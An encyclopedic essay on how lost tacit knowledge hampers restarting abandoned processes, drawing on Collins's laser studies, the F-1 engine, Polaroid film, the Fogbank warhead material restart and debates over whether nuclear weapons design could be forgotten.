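# How lost tacit knowledge makes abandoned processes hard to restart

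## Tacit knowledge and where a working process keeps it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot. They pass it on through practice and contact. Every working process depends on some of it, as well as on the explicit knowledge in drawings, recipes and manuals. Together, the two make up an organization's know-how, which is everything it needs to know to run the process. When the work stops, or goes to a contractor or a machine, the documents can survive in an archive for decades, but the tacit knowledge fades as people forget, retire and die. An organization that later wants the work back may no longer be able to do it.

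One example is the F-1 rocket engine, five of which powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took American astronauts to the Moon. According to Space.com's *Blast from the Past* (2013), 65 F-1s flew between 1967 and 1973. Forty years later, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama wanted to learn from the engine for a new heavy rocket. Nick Case, one of the engineers, said in a NASA release carried by Space War that they pulled the drawings and data packages and studied an engine that Marshall had on hand. But even with the design and a budget, NASA could not simply order another F-1. Workers had built each engine by hand, with quirks that never reached the drawings, and nobody at Marshall had real experience with a kerosene engine of that size. So Case and his colleagues took an old engine apart to see how it worked.

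### What people know and cannot write down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). His example is a cyclist, who can keep his balance without being able to explain how, even if his theory of how he does it is entirely wrong. Polanyi argues that the cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts to carry it out. If he turns his full attention to those acts, he can no longer ride properly. Medical diagnosis is similar. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned at the bedside to recognize them.

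Polanyi answered two obvious objections. The first is that motion studies can identify the muscular acts that make up a skill. He agreed, but said they can never do so completely, and that a learner who has mastered the separate acts must still find the knack of coordinating them. The second is that people teach skills, so they must be able to put them into words. Polanyi replied that teaching succeeds only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions. The pupil has to close the gap between instruction and performance by discovering something the teacher could not tell him. A manual requires the same effort from its readers, so an unchanged manual can become much less useful once the people who could have helped them have left.

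A plainer definition is enough for industrial work. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed nearly fifty people from nuclear weapons laboratories, give one in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Explicit knowledge can be set down in words or symbols, so a document or computer file can carry it to someone who has never met the people who hold it. Tacit knowledge has not been fully set down in this way, so documents alone cannot store it or pass it on effectively. The definition covers both knowledge that cannot be written down and knowledge that nobody has got round to writing down. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that explicit knowledge is safe, short of a social catastrophe, when many people hold copies of it, but that tacit knowledge can die out if no new practitioners learn it. They then apply this argument to the design of nuclear weapons.

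### Copying a laser

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how far a competent group can get with documents alone by following a new kind of laser from one laboratory to the next. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser ("transversely excited atmospheric"), a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, in 1970. At such pressures an electrical discharge through the gas normally breaks down into an arc. The Canadians prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to build up and by sending them across the axis of the laser. The device was fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, mostly for equipment that any laser laboratory would already own. Collins reports in *The TEA Set* (1974) that in the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length, and later those of the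 five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using sources that included preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Often the first attempt after a visit still failed, and the builders had to go back for more information. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself. Another British group, which entered the field too late for the sample, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. They gave up when it did not work and they could not explain why.

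Part of the trouble was that the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One developer told Collins that he had four theories of the device, which contradicted each other. The source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of one model's electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and one laboratory found the job impossible. But another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers ran well. Everyone thought the inductance of a transformer was insignificant, but it determined whether one laboratory's laser worked.

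Seven laboratories make a small sample, and Collins thought the case unusually favourable to his argument. The field was so new that its members could have picked up little of the necessary craft as students. Some scientists also withheld information deliberately, since the university groups saw each other as competitors. One said he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The literature had also improved by the time Collins published, when one journal article gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers. But an American group that set out to build from the article began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

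*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar delay that Collins came across many years later, in attempts to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million, and for about twenty years nobody elsewhere came close. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian experimenter then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. He came back the next summer, and after another week's work the group measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributes only some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Western physicists had also doubted the Russian figures and suspected that the Russians had special crystals.

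### Unwritten, bodily and collective knowledge

The laser builders' difficulties were of several sorts, and Collins later tried to pull them apart. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, a book of 2010, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- Relational tacit knowledge merely happens to be unwritten. Someone is keeping a secret, or it does not occur to the expert that the learner needs to be told.
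- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Science could describe it in principle, though the description would not make anyone a cyclist.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life.

Collins saw no way to make collective tacit knowledge explicit by building step by step on what is known now. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, he gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how much variation is acceptable in the finished product requires collective knowledge. He adds that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and all feel the same to someone who lacks them.

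So it is hard to tell which kind of tacit knowledge a given failure involves. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book, treats the craft knowledge that delays transfers between laboratories as collective, whereas Collins says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. Collins finds relational knowledge the least theoretically interesting kind, but Michael Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that it deserves more attention. For restarts this seems right, because relational knowledge is what an organization could have written down while the people who had it were still there.

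A single missing instruction can ruin equipment and delay a project. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) recounts how Iran's engineers had the materials and plenty of information to make uranium centrifuges, yet a significant number of the machines destroyed themselves. The technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The engineers learned by trial and error that the technicians had to wear fabric gloves. Carrigan estimates that they lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks before they found this out.

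The worst case for a restart is what Collins, in the sapphire study, called unrecognized knowledge. An experimenter does something in a certain way without realizing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. This does no harm while the work goes on. After a stop, there is nobody left to imitate, and the habit is missing from the records because nobody was aware of it. The makers of Fogbank, a material in US nuclear warheads, ran into such a gap.

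### Where the know-how sits

Polaroid film shows that some parts of a process last longer than others. Polaroid's last instant-film factory, at Enschede in the Netherlands, stopped production in June 2008. According to Technologist's *The Impossible Project*, the entrepreneur Florian Kaps found €180,000 to take over the lease and the machines, and a small company called The Impossible Project set out to make film there again. The company had the building, the equipment and some former Polaroid engineers, but it could not make the old film.

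People are the first place to look for know-how. Their skill decays without practice, but it can outlast their employer. Stephen Herchen, who led the technical work at Impossible, had spent thirty years at Polaroid, and PetaPixel's *Inside the Only Polaroid Factory in the World* (2026) reports that a few workers from the Polaroid era are still at Enschede. Hiring such a person is often the quickest way to get a process going. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes how physicists in the 1930s struggled to build cyclotrons, the early particle accelerators, from the papers the Berkeley inventors had published. Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimenter in Washington, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work.

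Some know-how is spread across a team rather than held by any one member. The engineers who took the F-1 apart found a hole in the injector plate where the driller had started in the wrong spot, then moved over and carried on. The original builders had accepted the plate for flight. Judging which flaws an engine could tolerate would have drawn on the knowledge of designers, machinists and test crews who saw each other's results. If such a team breaks up, its members may all remember their own part and still be unable to reproduce the judgement.

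Records last best, but the things they refer to change. A part number is useful only while a manufacturer still supplies the part. Tools wear out or get scrapped. The special tools for opening up an F-1 engine were gone, so the NASA team had to make its own. Hagley's *Impossible Project* (2016) describes most of the machines at Enschede as apparently more than fifty years old.

Tacit knowledge can also be built into tools. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Later, laboratories could buy a machine for it. Building know-how into a machine makes a process far easier to spread, and moves that know-how from the laboratory to the machine's maker.

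Suppliers hold know-how that the customer never had. Polaroid's suppliers had gone bankrupt by the late 2000s, and most of its custom chemicals were no longer available. Workers also tune a process to the particular raw materials they have. Andrew Billen, who runs film manufacturing at Enschede, told PetaPixel's source that each coated batch of positive and negative layers comes out different, "even in the old days", and that the factory adjusts its developing paste to match them. Temperature and humidity contribute to the variation, and the coating is only microns thick. A crew that changes suppliers has to relearn how to correct for the material.

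### Rusty, recoverable or gone

How hard a process is to restart depends on what survives the stoppage. In the mildest case, people still have the skill but are out of practice. Collins estimated that anyone who had built the simpler kind of TEA laser could build another in a few days, while newcomers with the full literature were failing to build one. He was describing people in recent practice, so a builder returning after ten years would need longer, but would still know what a working laser looks like and which details to worry about.

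The F-1 is an example of the middle case, in which an organization has lost the skill but people can recover much of it from records and surviving hardware. The Marshall team scanned every part of the dismantled engine to make a computer model, and replaced the deteriorated seals on a second engine's gas generator, the small burner that drives the pumps. They fired the generator for 20 seconds on January 10, 2013. Some of the engine's original engineers also contributed to the wider effort, so the knowledge did not come entirely from records and hardware. The team revived only one component, which is far short of restarting production.

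Polaroid film is an example of reinvention, which means working out a process again because too little of the old know-how survives, or is still usable, to resume it. The company restarting production said in an announcement, quoted in Make:'s *The Impossible Project*, that it would "re-invent and re-start" production. It restarted the machines, and five engineers worked out a new chemical formula by reverse engineering. The first film, in 2010, took more than an hour to develop a picture, and the quality was unreliable. By 2015 the company was selling over a million packs a year.

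MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that reinvention need not be any easier than the original invention, since there is no sufficient set of instructions to copy. It may also be impossible to tell whether the old skill has been recovered. Modern archaeologists have taught themselves to knap flint, but they cannot be sure that they do it as Palaeolithic people did. Still, the second inventor has the advantage of knowing that the thing can be done. A physicist told Collins that the helium–neon laser takes so much patience to line up that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. Dennis, writing about weapons programmes, thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a determined effort, but expects it to cause more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait.

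### Other things that block a restart

When a restart fails or never happens, other causes are often at least as important as lost know-how. Even a Polaroid chemist who remembered the old formula perfectly could not have used it in 2010, because the ingredients were no longer sold and environmental standards had become stricter. The factory had closed because demand fell after digital cameras took over a market in which people had once shot more than a billion instant pictures a year. An article in The Space Review argues that NASA would not want to build the Saturn V from its old blueprints even if it could, since modern tools and materials allow lighter and stronger parts. The absence of new Saturn Vs is therefore weak evidence that the skill has been lost.

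These losses tend to come together. The political scientist Nick Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of its unravelling. To separate the losses in a particular case, it helps to ask whether the old crew could make the product today if they returned with the skills they had on the last day of production. If they could not make it either, the obstacle lies in the plant, the supplies or the rules. If they could, but nobody would pay for it, the obstacle is demand. Know-how is what is missing only if the old crew would succeed where the present one fails, with the same equipment and materials.

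## The Fogbank case: a step nobody knew mattered

Fogbank is a material in some American nuclear warheads, and probably the best-known case of an organization that stopped making something and then struggled to make it again. The US government keeps secret what the material is, what it does in a warhead and how to make it, so the public history consists of dates, budgets and decisions. Most of it comes from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the public summary of a classified audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The GAO was examining the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that looks after the warheads. It interviewed officials at the weapons laboratories and plants, and in the armed services that use the weapons.

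### From closure to restart

Fogbank was made at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the journalist Jonathan Last writes that production ran from 1975 until 1989, when the last W76 warheads for the Navy's submarine missiles were finished. By 1993 the building was due for decommissioning. NNSA says the decision to stop making Fogbank came in the early 1990s, after production of another warhead, the W88, had ended. Workers later dismantled the production facilities and left only a pilot plant with a few machines, which had made small quantities of Fogbank for tests.

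Closing the plant probably looked harmless at the time. Until then the United States had replaced its ageing warheads with new designs, so a material could go out of production along with the warheads that used it. But in 1992 the country stopped underground nuclear testing and therefore suspended work on new, untested designs. The government chose to keep the existing warheads indefinitely and replace the parts that aged. In 2000 NNSA began a programme to extend the life of the W76, which required Fogbank again. New production first succeeded in 2008, fifteen to nineteen years after the plant closed, depending on which closure date is right.

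In Last's telling, engineers opened the old warheads, came across Fogbank and had no idea how to reproduce it. GAO gives a less dramatic account, in which NNSA listed Fogbank among the highest risks of the W76 programme at the start. The material was difficult to make, the makers had kept few records in the 1980s, almost everyone with expertise in producing it had retired or left, and there was no plant. NNSA knew it had a knowledge problem and drew up a plan to deal with it.

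### A plan in three parts

NNSA planned to build a new plant at Y-12 early enough to relearn the process before full production began. It also planned to run trials in the pilot plant during construction and to develop a substitute material that was easier to make, but it carried out none of these plans as intended.

The planners decided that two years would be enough to test and perfect the process. They set March 2005 as the new plant's start date and scheduled construction backwards from it, with no allowance for delay. The contractor then underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor disagreed about which safety guidelines applied and how to interpret them, and late in the project NNSA told the contractor to follow stricter ones. This required extra work, such as installing equipment that could withstand earthquakes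 and severe weather. The manager of the W76 programme could not resolve these problems, because Y-12 ran the construction and reported to a site office outside the manager's authority. When the March date passed, the manager took the matter to headquarters without result, and the plant started about a year late.

| Milestone | Planned date | Actual or revised date |
|---|---|---|
| New Fogbank plant starts operating | March 2005 | About a year later |
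| First refurbished W76 | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy starts putting refurbished warheads on submarines | April 2008 | April 2009 |

The pilot plant could have made up for some of the lost time. NNSA used it from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to higher-priority programmes, including the refurbishment of the W87 warhead and the B61 bomb. It funded the pilot plant again in 2004, when it could see that the new plant would be late. NNSA learned from trials at the pilot plant that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, and it adjusted the process. But it did less of this work than it had planned, and according to GAO it missed chances to learn more before the new plant opened.

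NNSA considered a substitute for Fogbank in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. The W87 refurbishment should have taught it otherwise, since that project had run about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, in part because NNSA was restarting production facilities that had been idle for years. In its own review of the lessons, NNSA warned against assuming that it could make something again just because it had made it before.

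Other reasons for staying with Fogbank were sounder. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was responsible for the nuclear part of the refurbished warhead, did not yet have computer models good enough to show that another material would behave in exactly the same way, and nobody could settle the question with a nuclear test. The Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because it had been used in past tests. This preference also made the restart harder, because NNSA had to match the old material closely enough for the old test results to remain useful. It had little freedom to change the material, even in ways that looked better on paper.

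### The bad batches

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort, "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and the production plants. GAO describes Code Blue as an attempt to meet the September deadline, so it must have started earlier than September 2007, the date Last gives. The attempt failed. NNSA delayed the first warhead by a year and returned to the idea of a substitute, this time with better computer models.

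Production finally succeeded in the spring of 2008, according to *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group. NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead that September and announced in its February 2009 newsletter that a refurbished W76 had entered the stockpile (NNSA 2009).

In the meantime, the Navy had to replace ageing parts in the old warheads. To finish the programme on the original date, NNSA raised the number of warheads it planned to refurbish each year, though its production officials told the auditors that they might not manage this without extra resources. Oak Ridge Today's *NNSA achieves 50 percent production W76-1 units* (2014) reports that the programme was half finished and on track in October 2014. NNSA delivered the last warheads in 2018, apparently having made up the year lost at the start.

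### An impurity the product needed

Los Alamos gave a technical cause for the bad batches in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". GAO's public report doesn't give one. Most of what follows comes from the extracts and summary of the Los Alamos article in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret Nobody Can*.

Most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, so NNSA's staff reconstructed it from historical records and ran it in a new plant that met modern health and safety requirements. The Fogbank they made was too pure to work, because a modern cleaning step had removed an impurity that the product needed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered. Their cleaning methods had happened to leave enough of it behind, so nobody had reason to measure it or record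 that it was needed. Once NNSA understood this, it changed the process to make sure the impurity was present.

Competent people could therefore follow the records and still fail. The laser builders Collins interviewed were similarly surprised by their transformer, but they could call a laboratory that had a working laser. No other plant was making Fogbank when the batches went wrong in 2007.

### Lost knowledge and knowledge nobody had

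Nobody forgot the impurity in the Fogbank case, because nobody had known it mattered, though people usually tell the story as one of forgetting. Knowledge can be lost only if somebody once had it. For example, a worker might learn from experience that a machine needs adjusting on humid days, then retire without telling anyone. Better records or an interview before the worker left would have saved that knowledge.

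A process can also depend on a condition that nobody has ever identified, so nobody can write it down or ask retired staff about it. The process keeps working as long as the plant, the supplies and the routine stay the same, but its operators cannot tell which parts of the routine are essential. The plant meets the condition by accident, so "knowledge" is not quite the right word for what is lost when the process stops.

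Collins's unrecognized knowledge comes close to this, but an unnoticed habit belongs to a person, who can bring it to the new site. With Fogbank, the condition came from the old cleaning method, and a veteran of the 1980s working in the new plant would have used the new method like everyone else.

The old crew would therefore presumably have made good Fogbank in the old plant with the old methods, but they might well have made the same bad batches in the new one. They could not have explained what was wrong, but they would still have been useful. According to the Los Alamos article, the original makers had seen similar production failures, and someone who remembered them might have recognized the signs. Veterans might also have objected to a change in the cleaning method simply because they distrusted changes to a sensitive process.

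A long stop makes such a dependence much harder to find. If Y-12 had kept its plant open and introduced the better cleaning step in an ordinary year, the operators would have suspected that change when batches went bad, and they could have gone back to the old method while they investigated. Instead, NNSA had a new building, new equipment, mostly new staff and new safety rules, and nobody had made a successful full-scale batch for at least fifteen years, so any of these differences could have caused the failures.

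Good records and overlapping generations of staff protect knowledge that somebody has. When a process may depend on something nobody knows about, it is safer to restart with the old equipment and methods, even if they look crude, and then change one thing at a time. The pilot plant was the natural place to do this, but more work there would have exposed the problem only if the trials had included the new cleaning step.

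The title of the Los Alamos article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained," is only partly right. NNSA regained the ability to make Fogbank, but its knowledge about the impurity was new. Fogbank's makers now deliberately control the impurity, which their predecessors got right by luck. NNSA says the new material is "as good as, if not better than," the original.

### What the $69 million paid for

GAO puts the cost overrun at $69 million and divides it as follows:

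- $22 million to solve the Fogbank production problems
- $23 million to develop the substitute material
- $24 million to keep Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby during fiscal year 2008

The widely repeated figure of $92 million is too high because it counts the $23 million twice. The mistake probably goes back to Last, who wrote that NNSA had spent $23 million on finding an alternative and then "an additional $69 million" before it could make Fogbank. The auditors included the $23 million in the $69 million.

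Less than a third of the money went into fixing Fogbank. NNSA spent slightly more than that on Pantex, the Texas plant that could not begin assembling refurbished warheads in September 2007 as planned. Part of the Pantex money kept up the assembly technicians' skills, so that the loss of know-how at Y-12 would not lead to another at Pantex. The substitute for Fogbank ended up as a backup. In August 2009 NNSA still intended to certify it but had no plan to use it in the W76, because both NNSA and the Navy wanted the warheads to be alike.

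The restart cost more than $69 million in total, because that figure covers only the overrun. It excludes the money NNSA had always expected to spend on a new plant and on relearning the process, as well as the Navy's expenses with its old warheads. The overrun was still small beside the W76 programme as a whole, at roughly 2 percent of NNSA's baseline cost of about $3.1 billion in fiscal year 2009. That baseline is only a rough guide, since NNSA kept changing both its accounting and the number of warheads to refurbish. The figure went from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion and back down to $2.7 billion in successive years.

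### Forgetting or mismanagement

GAO's auditors wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". Newspapers simplified this. Edwards (2009), in *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles*, wrote in the Sunday Herald that American scientists had forgotten how to make a component of the warhead. GAO's statement is well supported. Los Alamos agreed that most of the original staff were gone, and NNSA had set aside time to relearn the process from the beginning. But GAO's explanation, that the makers had kept few records and the experts had left, does not account for the impurity. Enough records survived for NNSA to reconstruct the process, and even a complete record of what the makers knew in the 1980s would not have mentioned the impurity.

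In August 2009 NNSA published a question-and-answer document that quoted the auditors' sentence and rejected it. NNSA wrote that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it". It said that it had needed to recreate a production capacity from the start, and that anyone who begins making a technically complex material must expect difficulties. Taken literally, this is defensible, because a recipe of sorts did survive and the missing information had never been part of it.

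It is weaker as an answer to the auditors. In the same text, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted in full, NNSA conceded that many of the experienced staff had retired and that this had complicated the work. It did not dispute that the makers had kept few records. It had not objected to that point in its published reply to GAO's draft in December 2008 either. That reply said NNSA generally agreed with the report, though the agency sent further comments separately in classified form. An agency that still has a recipe but has lost most of the people who knew how to work from it has lost the know-how that matters for a restart. Polanyi's argument that a reader has to close the gap between an instruction and its performance applies here.

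NNSA also had reasons to be defensive that summer. A group of senators wanted the government to fund the modernization of the weapons complex, and Walter Pincus had written in the Washington Post that the Fogbank experience showed weaknesses critics had long complained of, including the lack of a trained nuclear workforce. *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009), a reply to Pincus from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, used the auditors' findings to argue that poor planning and managerial incompetence contributed at least as much to the trouble as any shortage of trained workers or modern facilities.

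The dates largely support this. GAO noted that the one-year delay in starting the plant corresponded almost exactly to the one-year delay in the programme. The plant started in about the spring of 2006, and NNSA was making usable Fogbank in the spring of 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about the two years that planners had allowed, even with the unknown impurity. If the plant had opened on time, the first warhead might have been on time too.

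That is not certain, because Code Blue involved the laboratories and plants across the weapons complex, and a team working at an ordinary pace from 2005 might have needed more than two years. Still, management decisions explain the delay better than the other explanations do. NNSA had admitted part of this when it wrote in its reply to GAO that its funding priorities had kept it from fully carrying out the risk plan for one of the weapons.

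NNSA needed two years because the original plant had closed, not because of bad management. Some of the bad management also resulted from lost practice. The Fogbank plant was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in thirty years, and the auditors thought that a lack of recent experience with construction projects and safety guidelines had made problems more likely.

NNSA's refurbishment of the B61 bomb in the same years shows how much can depend on decisions unrelated to skill. The bomb contained a plastic that NNSA no longer made. Tests suggested that the old plastic could not be reused, so NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better one, but could not produce it. The tests, however, followed a military requirement from the 1960s that the armed forces no longer needed. Once they dropped it, NNSA took the old plastic it needed from other B61s it was dismantling, so nobody had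 to relearn how to make it.

Fogbank has since been used to support opposite policies. Supporters of the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design, cited cases like it to argue that old warheads could not be kept going indefinitely while materials changed and skilled staff left. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* draws the opposite conclusion from the Los Alamos article, arguing that NNSA had only needed to give the restart some emphasis. That understates the difficulty, since Code Blue gave the restart great emphasis and still missed its deadline. But NNSA did eventually get its material without a new warhead. GAO has used the case more narrowly. In March 2020 one of its directors, Allison Bawden, reminded Congress of the Fogbank delay when she testified about high explosives for future warheads. According to The War Zone, she said that these would include some that NNSA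 had not produced at scale since 1993.

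## Whether a whole technology can be forgotten

Fogbank is one material in a few types of warhead. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether a country, or the world, could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons at all. Most people who wrote about defence assumed that it could not. One group of prominent American scholars had compared the discovery of the weapons to the discovery of fire and concluded that "it cannot be undone". MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that people could "uninvent" the bomb, in a limited sense, by letting the tacit part of the know-how die out. The argument has four steps:

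1. Designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit judgement as well as explicit knowledge.
2. People acquire that judgement only through practice, alongside others who already have it.
3. If the practice stops for long enough, the judgement disappears with the people who held it.
4. Anyone who then wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them, at least in part, even with good records.

They had in mind a break of perhaps two generations. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same summer, they concluded that somebody could reinvent the weapons after disarmament, but that doing so would be much harder than people commonly think.

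### What the designers could not write down

The evidence for the first two steps comes mainly from the interviews at the weapons laboratories. By the 1990s designers relied on very large computer programs, which they called codes, to simulate an explosion. The codes were the explicit knowledge most likely to be sufficient, but the designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that every code was an approximation. They counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. A designer therefore had to know which parts of a code to trust, and when. One tried to write this down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

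Production depended on the same judgement. Parts inevitably picked up small nicks and scratches, and discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost far too much. The plants sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which flaws mattered. In the late 1980s the designers at Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system.

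Newcomers to nuclear weapons design learned by working under senior designers. Interviewees said that even someone with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Senior colleagues reviewed every proposal, often harshly. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore, heard that perhaps one idea in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that men had wept when their ideas were reviewed. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy. A group that small could disappear within a generation through ordinary retirements if nobody joined it.

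Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in saying that their judgement depended on tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this problem themselves, and replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to vouch for their own programs.

That reply is reasonable. However, all but the oldest interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons with little margin for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that a cruder weapon is more forgiving, and that whether it requires experienced judgement is more open to dispute. The interviews are therefore good evidence about maintaining a modern arsenal, but weaker evidence about building a first bomb.

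### The trouble that later programmes had

The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War expected the first atomic bombs to be easy to design once they had the nuclear material. The theorist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining. The first staffing plan, from the autumn of 1942, called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from gaps in the physics, but much of it came from practical engineering problems that the planners had thought were simple.

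MacKenzie and Spinardi found that later programmes did not go much faster, even with access to the answers to those problems. This suggests that the solutions could not simply be written down.

| Programme | Help with design from an earlier programme | Start | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Diagram and description from a spy at Los Alamos | 1945 | 1949 |
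| Britain | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 |
| France | No significant contact known | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | Very little | About 1955 | 1964 |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb from papers supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on its design. Yuli Khariton, who led the project, asked for 70 people for his design centre. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed several times that number. He said later that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

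The British team included Fuchs himself and other veterans of Los Alamos. Their written records had stayed in America, so they compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to skip most of the laborious work. In 1944 the British had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people besides its industrial workers, over 1,000 of them on the weapon. The veterans knew what the finished product should be like, but often didn't know how to make the parts. The team also changed the design, partly for safety, so the bomb they built differed from the one they had meant to copy.

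Pakistan reportedly received a complete nuclear weapon design from China but still took several years to master it. An American official said that having the cookbook doesn't mean you can bake the cake on the first try. Dennis, relying on press reports, also judges that the design did little to speed up Pakistan's work.

Livermore's early failures are only limited evidence that written records are not enough to reproduce a technology. The laboratory opened in 1952 with formal access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and its first two tests failed. The first left the tower that had held the device standing. However, Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures partly reflect the risks of trying something new.

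MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the first test in every foreign programme they could document seems to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if local, personal skill is decisive. They also admitted that the dates in their table reflect both producing nuclear material and designing a weapon, since every country listed had to do both. Money and urgency mattered too. For these reasons, they declined to estimate how many months or years the design work takes. The record shows that documents, and even experienced people, saved later programmes less work than hoped, but it cannot show how much of the remaining work was due to missing tacit knowledge.

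Iraq's programme comes closer to isolating the effect. By the 1980s a country could buy much of the equipment that earlier programmes had built themselves, and Iraq bought a great deal of it from Western companies. It also had ample computing power and a thorough collection of the open literature. International inspectors examined the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and one assessment identified the lack of skilled personnel as its main weakness. But Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to take a harder route to the material, so the lack of skill was again only one of the causes.

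### The Nth Country Experiment

An American experiment from the 1960s appears to directly contradict the first step of the argument. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon from public sources alone. The name referred to the unknown "Nth" country that might be next to get the bomb.

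The work began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, without the face-to-face contact that Collins's laser builders had depended on, because the managers feared that a look of surprise might give something away.

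The organizers expected the project to take a year. It took three years and about three person-years of work, ending in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of the design. Dobson and Selden had chosen the more difficult of the two wartime approaches because it was a more interesting problem. After the test, they toured government agencies and briefed them without knowing whether their weapon would have worked. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, told them only after the last briefing that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

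Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that a lack of nuclear material, not a lack of know-how, holds countries back. The experiment supports this for a basic design on paper. Nobody on the team had designed a weapon before or been taught by anyone who had. MacKenzie and Spinardi's first two steps therefore cannot strictly hold for such a design.

Dobson and Selden's team never had to make anything. Its report assumed that the imaginary country had a reactor, processing plants, explosives factories and workshops, with several hundred workers. The hard part for the Soviet and British programmes had been getting such facilities to produce good parts. The report apparently contained enough detail for a machine shop to work from, though none ever tried.

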